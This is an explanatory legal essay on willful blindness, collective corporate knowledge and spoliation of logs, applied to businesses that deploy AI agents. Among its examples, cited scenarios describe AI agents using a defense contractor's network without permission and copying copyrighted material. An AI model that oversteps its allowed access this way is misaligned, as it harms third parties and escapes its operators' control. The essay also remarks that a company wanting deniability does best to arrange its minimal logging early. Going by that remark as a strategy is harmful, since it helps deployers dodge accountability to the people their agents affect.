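A stranger in Tijuana offered a man named Jewell $100 to drive a car into the United States. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a hidden compartment. Jewell denied knowing about the drugs, but there was evidence that he knew about the compartment, had good reason to guess what was in it, and avoided finding out. Although the crime was knowing possession, the trial judge told the jury it could convict Jewell if he was ignorant only because he had deliberately avoided learning the truth.

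In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. The majority reasoned that deliberate ignorance and knowledge are equally culpable, and that in ordinary speech people "know" things they aren't completely certain of. It also expected drug couriers to take full advantage if deliberate ignorance became a defense.

The majority in *Jewell* relied on section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute wrote as a template for criminal statutes. Under that section, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it doesn't. Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, pointed out in dissent that the jury had been given neither half of this definition. He imagined a child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package on holiday in Mexico. Even if the child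 carries it home determined not to learn what is inside, he is innocent unless he is aware that it very probably contains drugs. The Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, a model jury instruction, now includes both halves. It also bars jurors from finding knowledge if the defendant was simply negligent, careless or foolish.

The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a civil patent case in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything but its cosmetic features. The fryer carried no US patent markings because SEB had made it for sale abroad. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning that its design was a copy. The lawyer didn't find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began supplying fryers for the American market. The Court could think of no reason to withhold this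 information from the lawyer except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability".

Eight of the nine justices agreed that willful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) describes this as the first time the Court had held that willful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge. It adds that the standard could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. Kennedy dissented again, partly because the Court seemed to be settling a question of criminal law without hearing from criminal defense lawyers.

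### Why recklessness is not enough

The lower court ruled for SEB because Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk that SEB had a patent. The Supreme Court upheld the result but rejected that test, because a known risk can be far from highly probable and a person can be indifferent to a risk without trying to avoid the truth. The table applies these distinctions to a manager at the refund retailer.

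| State of mind | What the manager believes | What the manager does |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The agent is refusing valid returns | Leaves it running |
| Willful blindness | It very probably is | Takes a step to avoid finding out |
| Recklessness | There is a substantial risk that it is | Leaves it running |
| Negligence | Nothing is wrong, though a careful manager would have seen the risk | Leaves it running |

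A manager who lets the agent keep running despite seeing a one-in-five chance that it is refusing valid returns is probably reckless. Switching off the logs wouldn't make that manager willfully blind, because one in five is not a high probability, although the Court never defined "high" numerically.

A manager who is almost sure of the truth but does nothing is harder to classify. This manager already counts as knowing under the Model Penal Code, but doesn't meet the *Global-Tech* test, which requires a step to avoid the truth.

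### Three versions of the refund retailer

The kettle customer's contract claim doesn't depend on what anyone knew, so suppose that California, where the retailer also sells, made it a crime to knowingly refuse a promised refund.

Suppose the retailer logs everything until the third week of January, by which time 30 customers have complained and several have attached the Christmas promise. The head of customer service reads the complaints, asks the vendor to switch logging off, and tells a colleague that it would be better not to have a list. The head of customer service may already know about the customers who complained, but willful blindness matters for the others the agent refused. Both of its conditions seem easy to prove, because the complaints made further wrongful refusals highly probable and switching off the log was a deliberate step to avoid learning about them.

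The retailer's best defense would be that it had another motive, such as wanting to hold less personal data. If it had approved a plan to do so in November, the defense might well work. If the plan was dated the day after the complaints, it would look much like Pentalpha's silence toward its lawyer.

Now suppose the retailer never built logging. When its managers made that choice in May, nobody had complained and the agent hadn't yet refused anyone. They may have believed that AI agents often make mistakes, but that is different from believing that this agent was very probably refusing refunds the retailer owed. Even an incriminating email from May, saying that nobody can use records the company doesn't have, might not be enough. It would show a purpose to stay ignorant without awareness of any particular wrong, which is roughly the position of Kennedy's child with the package. The classic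 English example of willful blindness is an innkeeper who stays out of the back room because he believes people are gambling there, whereas this retailer made its choice before it had any such suspicion.

The managers may be practically certain that an agent handling so many cases makes some mistakes. A prosecutor would still have to connect that general certainty to the specific refusals in the charge.

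The retailer's position gets worse in January if complaints arrive and it decides not to add logging. It would then have the required belief, but it is unclear whether declining to start a log counts as a deliberate action. *Global-Tech* requires active efforts to avoid knowing. Yet the opinion cites an earlier appeals court ruling that an intentional failure to investigate was enough, and Pentalpha's most damaging step was staying silent. The English rule quoted in *Jewell* is broader, because it covers anyone who becomes suspicious and then deliberately asks no more questions.

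Finally, suppose the retailer keeps full logs and nobody reads them. If the Friday reviewer left and nobody thought to find a replacement, that is careless at most. If the head of customer service saw the complaints and then moved the reviewer to other work so that the January refusals would go unread, that starts to look like willful blindness. The log would prove what the agent did, but evidence of what managers believed would have to come from elsewhere, probably their emails.

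So a company that wants deniability does best to arrange it early. The retailer runs a fairly small risk of being found willfully blind if it chooses to log very little in May, before anyone suspects anything, and a much larger risk if it makes the same choice in January.

### How a company comes to know something

*The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, from the *University of Chicago Law Review*, traces the basic American rule on corporate knowledge to a 1909 Supreme Court decision that allowed courts to attribute to a company the knowledge of human agents acting within their authority. It also describes an obvious way around the rule, which is that managers could divide the work so that no single employee ever knew enough to be guilty.

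The best-known attempt to close this gap is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller two to four checks, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash. The bank had to report cash withdrawals of that size but didn't. The First Circuit upheld the bank's conviction on 31 counts, even though the jury had acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers on trial.

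The trial judge had told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and others knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that this would convict it for poor internal communication. The appeals court answered that large companies routinely divide knowledge among employees, and called the instruction "not only proper but necessary".

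The crime also required willfulness, so collective knowledge alone wasn't enough. The judge told jurors they could find willfulness in "flagrant organizational indifference", and to consider what the bank had done to teach its staff the law and check that they followed it. Weak training or checking could therefore count against the bank.

But the case may not have needed the collective theory, because a former teller testified that one head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) notes that the theory has appeared only sporadically in the case law.

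At the kettle retailer, the marketing manager knows about the 60-day promise, the head of customer service knows that the agent applies a 30-day limit, and the Friday reviewer has seen four refusals of returns made after 30 days. None of them has connected these facts. Under the collective theory, the retailer knows that its agent wrongly refused those four customers. The theory doesn't obviously extend to the 56 refusals that nobody opened, because it combines what employees know, and no employee knows about those.

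A contractor's knowledge can also count. American agency law normally treats a company as knowing what its agent (in the legal sense, a person acting on its behalf) learns about the matter the agent is handling. A consultant hired to review refund conversations would usually qualify as an agent, so the retailer would be treated as knowing about a bad finding even if the consultant never passed it on. A vendor that only stores the logs may not qualify, and its staff may have no reason to read them.

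### Hiding behind another company

Frederic Bourke, a co-founder of the accessory maker Dooney & Bourke, invested in Viktor Kozeny's plan to buy Azerbaijan's state oil company. The plan depended on bribing Azerbaijani officials. *Fortune* had called Kozeny the "Pirate of Prague". Bourke asked lawyers how investors could limit their liability. He and another investor then agreed to form separate American advisory companies, and Bourke joined their boards instead of the board of Kozeny's investment company.

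In *United States v. Kozeny* (2011), the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of Bourke, an investor, for conspiring to violate the US law against foreign bribery. Prosecutors mainly argued that Bourke actually knew about the bribes, and one of Kozeny's lawyers testified to explaining them to Bourke on a walk in Baku. But the court also found ample evidence of "conscious avoidance", another name for willful blindness. Bourke knew that corruption was pervasive in Azerbaijan and knew of Kozeny's reputation, and separate companies let him take part without learning what the investment company was doing. Troutman, a law firm, also lists Bourke's own spoken concerns about bribery among the evidence. The court thought the strongest evidence was a recording of a 1999 phone call between Bourke, a fellow investor and their lawyers.

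A deployer would come close to Bourke's position if, after complaints began, it moved its agent to an outside vendor on terms that kept the deployer from seeing the logs. That arrangement would be evidence against the deployer. But companies have many ordinary reasons to let a vendor run their software. If the retailer signed the vendor's standard contract before it suspected anything, it has done nothing like what Bourke did. The jury in Bourke's trial also heard that negligently failing to learn a fact was not enough to establish knowledge.

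### Does the agent's log count as the company's knowledge?

If a human clerk had refused all 60 customers, the law would treat the retailer as knowing whatever the clerk knew. With an AI agent, the same facts may be in a log that no person has opened. The ordinary rule doesn't cover this case, because it requires a person who knows something.

A 2020 Singapore case, *Quoine v. B2C2*, raised a similar problem. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange argued that one side knew this was a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked to what the programmer had known, since the program was deterministic and did only what its programmer had told it to. That approach works poorly for an agent built on a language model, because the retailer's staff wrote only a short set of instructions and nobody specified in advance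 how the agent would respond to each customer.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe how this gap can protect everyone involved. In their example, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and the AI creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material to produce it. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user's general request is no evidence of specific knowledge or willful blindness. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat how the AI system operates as evidence about the people behind it. The system's goals would indicate their intent, its ability to predict consequences would indicate what they could foresee, and its safety features would indicate how much care they took.

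This proposal could help where a company never built logging. If courts treat a system's design as evidence of whether the company took care, they can count the missing log against the company without deciding what any manager suspected. But that is closer to proving negligence than proving knowledge.

The law professor Mihailis Diamantis goes further in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), arguing that the law should treat a company's algorithms as part of its mind. On that view, the retailer might know about all 60 refusals as soon as its agent processed them.

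The rule for deciding what a company knows would strongly affect its incentive to keep logs. If the law treated a company as knowing whatever was in its logs, every entry would add to what it knew and give it a reason to log less. If the law treated the company as knowing whatever its agents had processed, logged or not, deleting a log would no longer remove the knowledge. The second rule is probably better for this reason, though some of the temptation would remain because customers would still struggle to prove what an agent had processed. It could also be very harsh, since a company whose agents handle a million messages a day would be treated as knowing things that no group of people could realistically read.

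A middle position may be sensible. Suppose a customer tells the refund agent about the Christmas promise. The retailer chose the agent to receive complaints, so a court could plausibly treat the message as notice to the retailer, much like a letter in its mailbox. There is also a stronger case for treating a warning from monitoring software as knowledge when it reaches a manager's queue than for treating an unread log entry among 10,000 others that way.

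All of this assumes that someone can connect the agent to the company. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a homeowner who lets an AI app improve a slow internet connection and declines to read the technical details. Dozens of agents from different companies work on the task, and the home network ends up using a defense contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and no company will admit to running the one that approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues call tying each action to a human principal "thin" identification. They propose a new kind of company, run by AI agents and owned by identifiable people, whose every act would carry a digital certificate. The certificate would show who was behind an act, but not what the owners knew.

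### What the company should have known

Many claims don't require actual knowledge. In negligence, constructive knowledge is often enough, which means the law treats a person as knowing what a reasonable person in that position would have known. For example, customers suing a retailer over leaked data could argue that it should have discovered that its AI agent was mixing up orders. The retailer couldn't defeat this argument by showing that its log was empty if a reasonable company would have recorded what the agent did.

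In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), barges sank in a storm while being towed by tugs that had no working radios to pick up the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A court could apply the same reasoning to deployers that don't log what their agents do, especially since logging is cheap.

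Constructive knowledge therefore applies both to the retailer that never built logging and to the one that never read its logs. The customers' case is probably easier to prove when unread logs exist, because their lawyer can show exactly what a reviewer would have found. Without a log, the lawyer has to persuade the court that monitoring would have revealed the problem in time, and much of the evidence for that never existed. Courts can separately penalize a company for losing records it had a duty to keep.

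The main limit is that constructive knowledge doesn't normally satisfy a law that requires actual knowledge. Kennedy's dissent in *Jewell* mentions cases that blurred this distinction by treating people as knowing what they had a duty to find out. If courts followed those cases, a statutory duty to monitor would make ignorance much less useful to a deployer. But *Global-Tech* weighs against this approach because it sharply distinguishes willfully blind defendants from negligent ones, whom it defines as those who should have known.

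### Directors and officers

In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors can be personally liable for having no way to find out about wrongdoing. In *Caremark* (1996), the court said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting legal violations to them. Under later cases, directors breach this duty if they never try to set up such a system, or if they set one up and consciously ignore it. Shareholders have to show bad faith, so directors who were only careless usually win.

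*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) got past the early stage at which most of these suits end. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about it. The shareholders obtained the board's minutes, which showed no discussion of listeria. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream. The lack of records hurt the directors here because it supported the claim that they had never tried to find out.

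In January 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to officers in a case against McDonald's former head of human resources, who had allegedly ignored signs of sexual harassment. Under the ruling, officers must gather and report information within their own areas. A few weeks later the same court dismissed the claims against the company's directors because they had responded to the warnings.

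If the kettle retailer were a Delaware company, its directors could probably ignore the refund agent without breaching this duty, since refunds are a small part of selling kitchen goods. Directors of a payments company whose agents move customers' money all day would be more exposed to a claim. They could be liable if they had never asked for any reports on the agents, or if they knew that nobody was reading the reports they had asked for.

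This duty applies before anyone suspects a particular wrong, a situation that the willful blindness doctrine mostly doesn't cover. It also gives senior managers a personal reason to look, which partly answers Coffee's worry that ignorance suits them. But shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company rather than the customers.

### Knowledge after Cox

Knowledge alone now carries less legal risk for some defendants. In about two years, music companies sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to infringe copyright. The music companies said Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

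In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out Cox's liability. Seven justices held that a service provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service for that use. Copyright owners can prove this only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or provided a service tailored to it. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. Ochoa (2026) points out in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the ruling seems to reject a test based on knowledge and material contribution that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years.

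Under the ruling, knowledge alone no longer makes such companies liable, so they have less reason to avoid learning about infringement and less reason to act on what they learn. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, warned that Cox could now abandon its policy of responding to infringement. The ruling also makes obsolete the safe harbor that protected internet providers from liability if they had a reasonable policy of cutting off repeat infringers, because providers have little use for it if they wouldn't be liable anyway.

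Sotomayor would have kept a wider form of liability for aiding wrongdoing but required more specific knowledge. Cox learned from the notices which connection had been used but not who had used it, and Sotomayor thought this "informational gap" defeated the claim. She compared the case with the Court's 2025 decision on American gun makers, who knew that some dealers sold guns illegally but not which dealers were supplying Mexican cartels. Her approach is fairer to a company that can't find out more. But a provider of AI agents could also benefit from it by keeping records too vague to show which customer gave a harmful instruction.

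Lower courts have begun to limit *Cox*. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes a photographer's case against Twitter, which allegedly ignored more than 100 notices about specific images. The judge refused to dismiss the case, distinguishing Twitter from Cox, which had at least tried to discourage infringement. The law firm tentatively concludes that *Cox* doesn't protect willful blindness to specific infringement. That reading may not survive an appeal, since the Supreme Court said that a company can't be held liable only because it knew about infringement and did too little to stop it. In another case, a judge allowed a claim that NVIDIA had given customers scripts for downloading a dataset containing pirated books, since the scripts plausibly had no lawful use.

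*Cox* is about secondary liability for someone else's copyright infringement. Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contributory Trademark Infringement After Cox Communications*, think the decision could unsettle trademark law too. *Cox* didn't overrule *Global-Tech*, and willful blindness still counts as knowledge in patent cases. *Cox* probably helps providers of AI agents more than deployers. If a retailer's agent copies a competitor's product photos onto the retailer's website, a court may treat the copying as the retailer's own act. Direct copyright infringement doesn't require knowledge, so *Cox* would be no defense.

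### Is deliberate ignorance as bad as knowledge?

The traditional justification for the willful blindness doctrine is that people who deliberately avoid the truth are as much to blame as people who know it. Kennedy doubted this in his *Global-Tech* dissent. He compared a lawyer who knowingly presents a client's perjury with one who avoids learning that the client is lying, and said it wasn't obvious that the two were equally culpable. He thought legislators should decide the question. He also argued that patent law exists to promote progress, so even a sound theory of blame would be a poor reason to extend patent liability. The majority replied that protecting people who deliberately stay ignorant of patents does nothing for progress.

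David Luban, a philosopher and law professor whose article *Contrived Ignorance* (1999) Kennedy cited, thinks the answer depends on why the person avoided knowing. Luban's "fox" intends to do wrong and avoids knowing in order to have a defense. The "ostrich" fears what the truth would require and might behave well if told. The fox seems as guilty as someone who knows, but the ostrich may be less guilty. A manager who switches off the refund log to keep the money is a fox. One who leaves the log unread for fear of finding more problems in an already difficult January is closer to an ostrich.

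Alexander Sarch, a legal philosopher, defends a limited version of the traditional view in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019). He argues that deliberate ignorance isn't always as bad as knowledge, but can be when the person has seriously failed in a duty to find out. This test suits companies better than Luban's, since a company's motives often mix several people's. It also makes the effort of looking relevant. The retailer's failure to look is much worse if it could have found the wrongful refusals in ten minutes from its log than if it had needed to interview 400 customers.

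Lawmakers may have a reason to punish the ostrich as severely as the fox, even if Luban is right that the ostrich is less to blame. A lighter penalty for ignorance gives every company that suspects a problem a reason not to confirm it. Equal penalties remove that reason, but they don't help with the retailer that chose in May to keep no logs. Sarch's approach could justify blaming that retailer if it had a strong enough duty to monitor its agent. The retailer still wouldn't count as willfully blind under the test in *Global-Tech*, because in May it had nothing in particular to suspect.

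## What happens in court when logs exist, and when they do not?

In the earlier invented figures, reading the logs became the cheaper choice once a company without logs had more than a 41% chance of paying for a harm. Courts can raise that chance by holding missing evidence against the company that should have had it. US federal courts rarely do this unless a record once existed and someone failed to preserve it, so a company that never made the record usually avoids this penalty.

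### Destroying a log and never keeping one

Spoliation means destroying or failing to keep evidence that a party has a duty to preserve. A court can penalize it by drawing an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. Since December 2015, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has governed lost electronic records in US federal courts.

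*Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, explains when a court can act over a lost record. The party that lost the record must have had a duty to preserve it because of current or anticipated litigation, and must have failed to take reasonable steps to do so. The record must also be impossible to restore or replace. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". The court can draw an adverse inference, dismiss the case or enter judgment without a trial only if it finds that the party acted with "intent to deprive" its opponent of the information.

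Grimm (2015), a federal judge, notes that the rule doesn't create a duty to preserve anything. It relies on an older common-law duty, which begins when a party can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. One customer's angry email about a kettle probably wouldn't trigger that duty, but a letter from a lawyer acting for 60 customers would. The retailer would then have to suspend any automatic deletion of the relevant entries. The rule would not require it to turn on logging it had never used.

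| What happened to the January refund log | Likely result under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| The retailer never switched logging on | No sanction, because it lost no record |
| The software deleted entries after 14 days, before anyone could foresee a lawsuit | No sanction |
| The lawyer's letter arrived and nobody remembered to stop the deletion | Measures to make up for the harm to the customers' case |
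| The letter arrived and a manager let the deletion run to keep the entries from the customers | Possibly an adverse inference or defeat without a trial |

When it is unclear whether a company ever kept a record, the company has an advantage in court, because the other side has to prove that the record existed. Deborah Reed broke her wrist at a cruise ship dance party in 2019 when another passenger spun her around. A security supervisor interviewed the man and later testified that staff normally switched on their body cameras for such interviews, but couldn't remember doing so that time. In *Reed v. Royal Caribbean Cruises Ltd*, Judge O'Sullivan (2021) refused to impose sanctions because Reed hadn't shown that the footage ever existed. The judge also didn't require the cruise line to swear that there was no footage. A deployer's customers would find it hard to prove that an agent's logs had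 existed, since most of the evidence about whether the agent was logging is inside the company.

The National Police Accountability Project (2022) argued for the opposite result in a brief to a Louisiana court. It contended that a police officer who fails to switch on a camera when department policy requires it has committed spoliation, partly because many cameras record constantly into a short buffer and overwrite it unless the officer presses a button. This is an advocacy group's argument, not a court's ruling, but it fits AI agents rather well. An agent's software has to hold the customer's message and the agent's reply in memory while it works, so not logging them means discarding text that briefly existed.

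In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued TorrentSpy, a website that helped people find pirated films. TorrentSpy didn't keep logs of its visitors, and argued that an order to produce them would force it to create new records. The court held that the data already existed in the server's temporary memory and ordered the site to start saving it, but declined to punish the site for not having saved it earlier. A deployer in the same position might have to start logging in the middle of a lawsuit, but face no penalty for not having done so before.

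Routine deletion is also fairly safe legally if it happens early enough, just as willful blindness is safer when it begins early. The MGM National Harbor casino in Maryland recorded over its security footage after 14 days unless management had reported an incident. EDRM's *Felder Part 3 of 4* (2024) explains that a federal court found no spoliation in the casino's case in 2024.

Once the duty to preserve evidence begins, a court can penalize a party for carelessly losing it, but the penalties are limited. In *Perez v. Molina* (S.D.N.Y. 2025), a federal court found that the defendants had failed to take reasonable steps to keep video footage and that the loss had harmed the plaintiff, but it couldn't infer that they meant to deprive him of it. A court that makes such findings can still let the jury hear about the loss, treat certain facts as proven or bar a defense. According to *Amended Rule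 37(e)*, one court stopped a party from offering testimony about what had been on a missing stretch of video. If the retailer lost its log, a similar order might stop the Friday reviewer from telling the jury that the entries had looked fine.

Intent is much harder to prove. Richard Hoffer sued police officers in Yonkers, New York, for using excessive force. One officer testified to using a taser on him twice and said that the video of the first use "had somehow been overwritten". Hoffer's girlfriend testified that she had heard another officer with a USB drive say that it showed everything the police did and nothing that Hoffer did. The trial judge refused to give an adverse inference instruction, partly because it wasn't clear that the first video had ever existed, and the jury found for the officers. The Second Circuit upheld that decision in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025). It held that knowingly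 losing a record isn't enough for the instruction unless the purpose was to deprive the other side of it, although the other side has to prove that purpose only on the balance of probabilities.

A separate legal duty to keep logs, like the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act, would give an American plaintiff only limited help. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), another *Judicature* article, quotes the committee that drafted the rule as saying that such a duty doesn't necessarily mean the party owed the same duty to its opponent in litigation. Breaking it can still be evidence of intent. A company that normally kept its logs for six months, but didn't keep those from the third week of January, would struggle to show that the loss was accidental.

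Leaving the logs with a vendor doesn't protect a company either, if its contract lets it obtain them. *Rule 37(e)* explains that such a right gives a party enough control over the records to face sanctions if it fails to preserve them. Courts have penalized a party whose records disappeared because it stopped paying the company that stored them. A deployer with no contractual right to the logs is safer, at least under this rule, but the customers' lawyer could still subpoena the vendor, which may have no reason to protect the deployer.

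### Europe's presumption of defect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on product liability makes withholding evidence riskier, whatever the motive. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date that the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed from 9 December.

Suppose an oven manufacturer runs an AI support agent that can test customers' ovens over the internet. The agent turns on an oven and starts a fire, and the owner sues. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must require the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court must also consider trade secrets. It can order the manufacturer to present evidence in a form that people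 can easily understand. Under the Directive's recitals, in the text from the Council of the European Union, the manufacturer may also have to compile new documents from the material it holds. It therefore can't simply hand over ten million lines of raw log.

If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. If the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it. The manufacturer can rebut both presumptions. The owner doesn't have to show that the manufacturer meant to deprive her of the evidence, the point on which Hoffer lost.

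But a manufacturer that kept no log can argue that it hasn't failed to disclose anything, because it has no log at its disposal. The Directive partly closes this gap. Courts must presume a defect if the product doesn't meet mandatory safety requirements, and the recitals say this includes a product without the logging function that EU or national law requires. Courts must also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what she has to prove is likely. She wouldn't need to explain how the AI works internally.

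The presumption about missing logging functions will be narrow at first, because the AI Act's logging duties are narrow and don't apply yet. It also concerns whether the product can log, so if a deployer switches off a working logging function, the product itself probably still complies.

Injured people have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible, with a normal outer limit of ten years. A company may therefore have lawfully deleted its logs before anyone sues, as with a contract claim. The Directive doesn't specify whether that counts as failing to disclose, so national courts will probably have to decide.

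Many deployers fall outside these rules. The Directive mainly applies to manufacturers, which include AI providers even when they supply their software over the internet. A company that buys an agent and uses it is normally not a manufacturer. It can become one by developing an agent for its own use, or by substantially modifying a purchased one outside the original maker's control and putting it into service. It can also become one by putting its name on the agent, if doing so presents the company as the maker. Many businesses put their own branding on their customer service agent, so some may be closer to counting as manufacturers than they realize.

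The Directive excludes many losses besides the kettle refund. Only natural persons can claim. Injury includes medically recognized psychological harm, but damage to property used exclusively for work, or to any data used for work, doesn't count. Privacy breaches and discrimination don't count by themselves, which excludes a leaked order history and a CV sorter that unfairly rejects older applicants. Other laws may cover those harms, but without this presumption. The Directive therefore gives AI providers a good reason to keep evidence they can produce in court, but changes little for most deployers of office agents.

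### Google's disappearing chats

Google's internal chat system deleted all one-on-one chats after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on, according to a filing by the U.S. Department of Justice. When Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Google over its Android app store in August 2020, Google left automatic deletion on and let employees decide which chats to save. eDiscovery Today (2023) reports that in April 2021 the plaintiffs asked why the documents they had received contained so few chats.

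On 28 March 2023, Judge Donato (2023) ruled in *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation* that Google "intended to subvert the discovery process" when it failed to keep employee chats, as quoted in MLex's *Google sanctioned in US Play Store antitrust litigation* (2023). He ordered Google to pay the plaintiffs' legal costs for the sanctions motion, but also wrote that the lost chats would not decide the case, according to Fox Business' *Judge accuses Google of falling 'strikingly short' in retaining employee chat messages*. At the trial that December, the jury was told it could infer that the deleted chats would have hurt Google. It found for Epic, which had asked for changes to the app store but no damages.

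An appeals court upheld the verdict in the summer of 2025, and in October the Supreme Court refused to block the changes Donato had ordered, according to Fortune (2025). Google and Epic announced a settlement in November. In July 2026 they withdrew their request to modify Donato's order, but they haven't abandoned the settlement, according to MacRumors' *Google and Epic Abandon Injunction Modification Request* (2026). Google told the court it would keep complying with the order, MLex's *Google, Epic withdraw bid to modify US Play Store injunction* (2026) reports.

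The same chat practices came up in the US government's two antitrust cases against Google, over search and advertising technology. The judges criticized Google in August 2024 and April 2025 but imposed no sanctions for the chats, having found against the company on other evidence. So nobody can say how much the deletion harmed Google, or whether the missing messages would have been worse for it than the inference.

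Google got into trouble because it left deletion on when it could foresee a lawsuit, not because its retention period was short. A deployer that deletes its agent logs after 14 days needs somebody who will hear about a legal threat within those 14 days and has the authority to stop the deletion. If the vendor controls the setting, the deployer also needs a quick way to reach the vendor.

### The crash data Tesla couldn't find

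In April 2019, a Model S using Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a package of video and sensor data and then deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it couldn't find the package. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that Tesla found it on its own servers after an expert for the plaintiffs recovered data from the car's computer. Tesla's lawyers said that the company had been clumsy but denied that it had hidden anything.

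The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* used vehicle data to argue that the car had detected what was ahead and done too little about it. The data also helped Tesla by showing that the driver had been pressing the accelerator. On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for $129 million in compensatory damages, a share of about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla said after the trial that it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

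The jury didn't explain its figures, so it is impossible to tell how much of the $200 million was for the crash itself and how much was for the years of missing data. But the case shows that counting on a record to stay lost is a weak plan. An AI agent's actions also leave traces in several places. If the refund agent logged in to the courier's system with someone's old password, the courier would probably have a record of it, and the vendor might too. A deployer that deleted its own copy would then be the only party in court without the evidence, including any that helped its case.

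### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. It sought ChatGPT's output logs as evidence of how often the chatbot reproduced its articles. OpenAI normally erased conversations within 30 days after users deleted them. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve, from then on, all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where users had asked for deletion or privacy law might require it.

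OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved. In November, Wang ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations after removing information that identified users. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them were unrelated to the case and offered to search for relevant ones instead. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on 5 January 2026. These rulings were about evidence, so they awarded no damages.

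In response to privacy objections, the court limited the sample, had names removed and restricted who could see the conversations, but it still required the company to produce logs that already existed. A retailer that keeps full transcripts of its refund conversations may therefore have to give an opponent's lawyer a large sample, including conversations with customers who have no part in the dispute.

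The preservation order also affected businesses that weren't involved in the lawsuit. If a company had built its agent on OpenAI's standard developer interface, OpenAI had to keep that agent's outputs too. The order exempted customers who had arranged for OpenAI to retain nothing, which favored those that had left the fewest records. A cautious company lawyer might well recommend a zero-retention contract as a result, and there are decent privacy reasons for one. But if the deployer keeps no log of its own either, nobody will be able to reconstruct what its agent did.

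### What lawyers keep off paper

A log records what the agent did, but somebody still has to work out why. Privilege, a legal right to keep certain documents out of a court case, strongly influences whether that person writes the answer down. In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The related work-product doctrine gives some protection to documents that a party or its lawyer prepares because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. The refund agent's log is an ordinary business record, and emailing it to a lawyer wouldn't make it privileged. A lawyer's memo about what the log means for the retailer's liability would probably be privileged.

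A report that explains why something went wrong is only sometimes protected from disclosure in court, as companies have learned from data breaches. After a hacker stole the data of about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers had the security firm Mandiant investigate. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers who were suing it. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, several regulators and its accountant. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. Steps that make a report useful, such as giving it to the people who run the systems, can therefore remove its legal protection.

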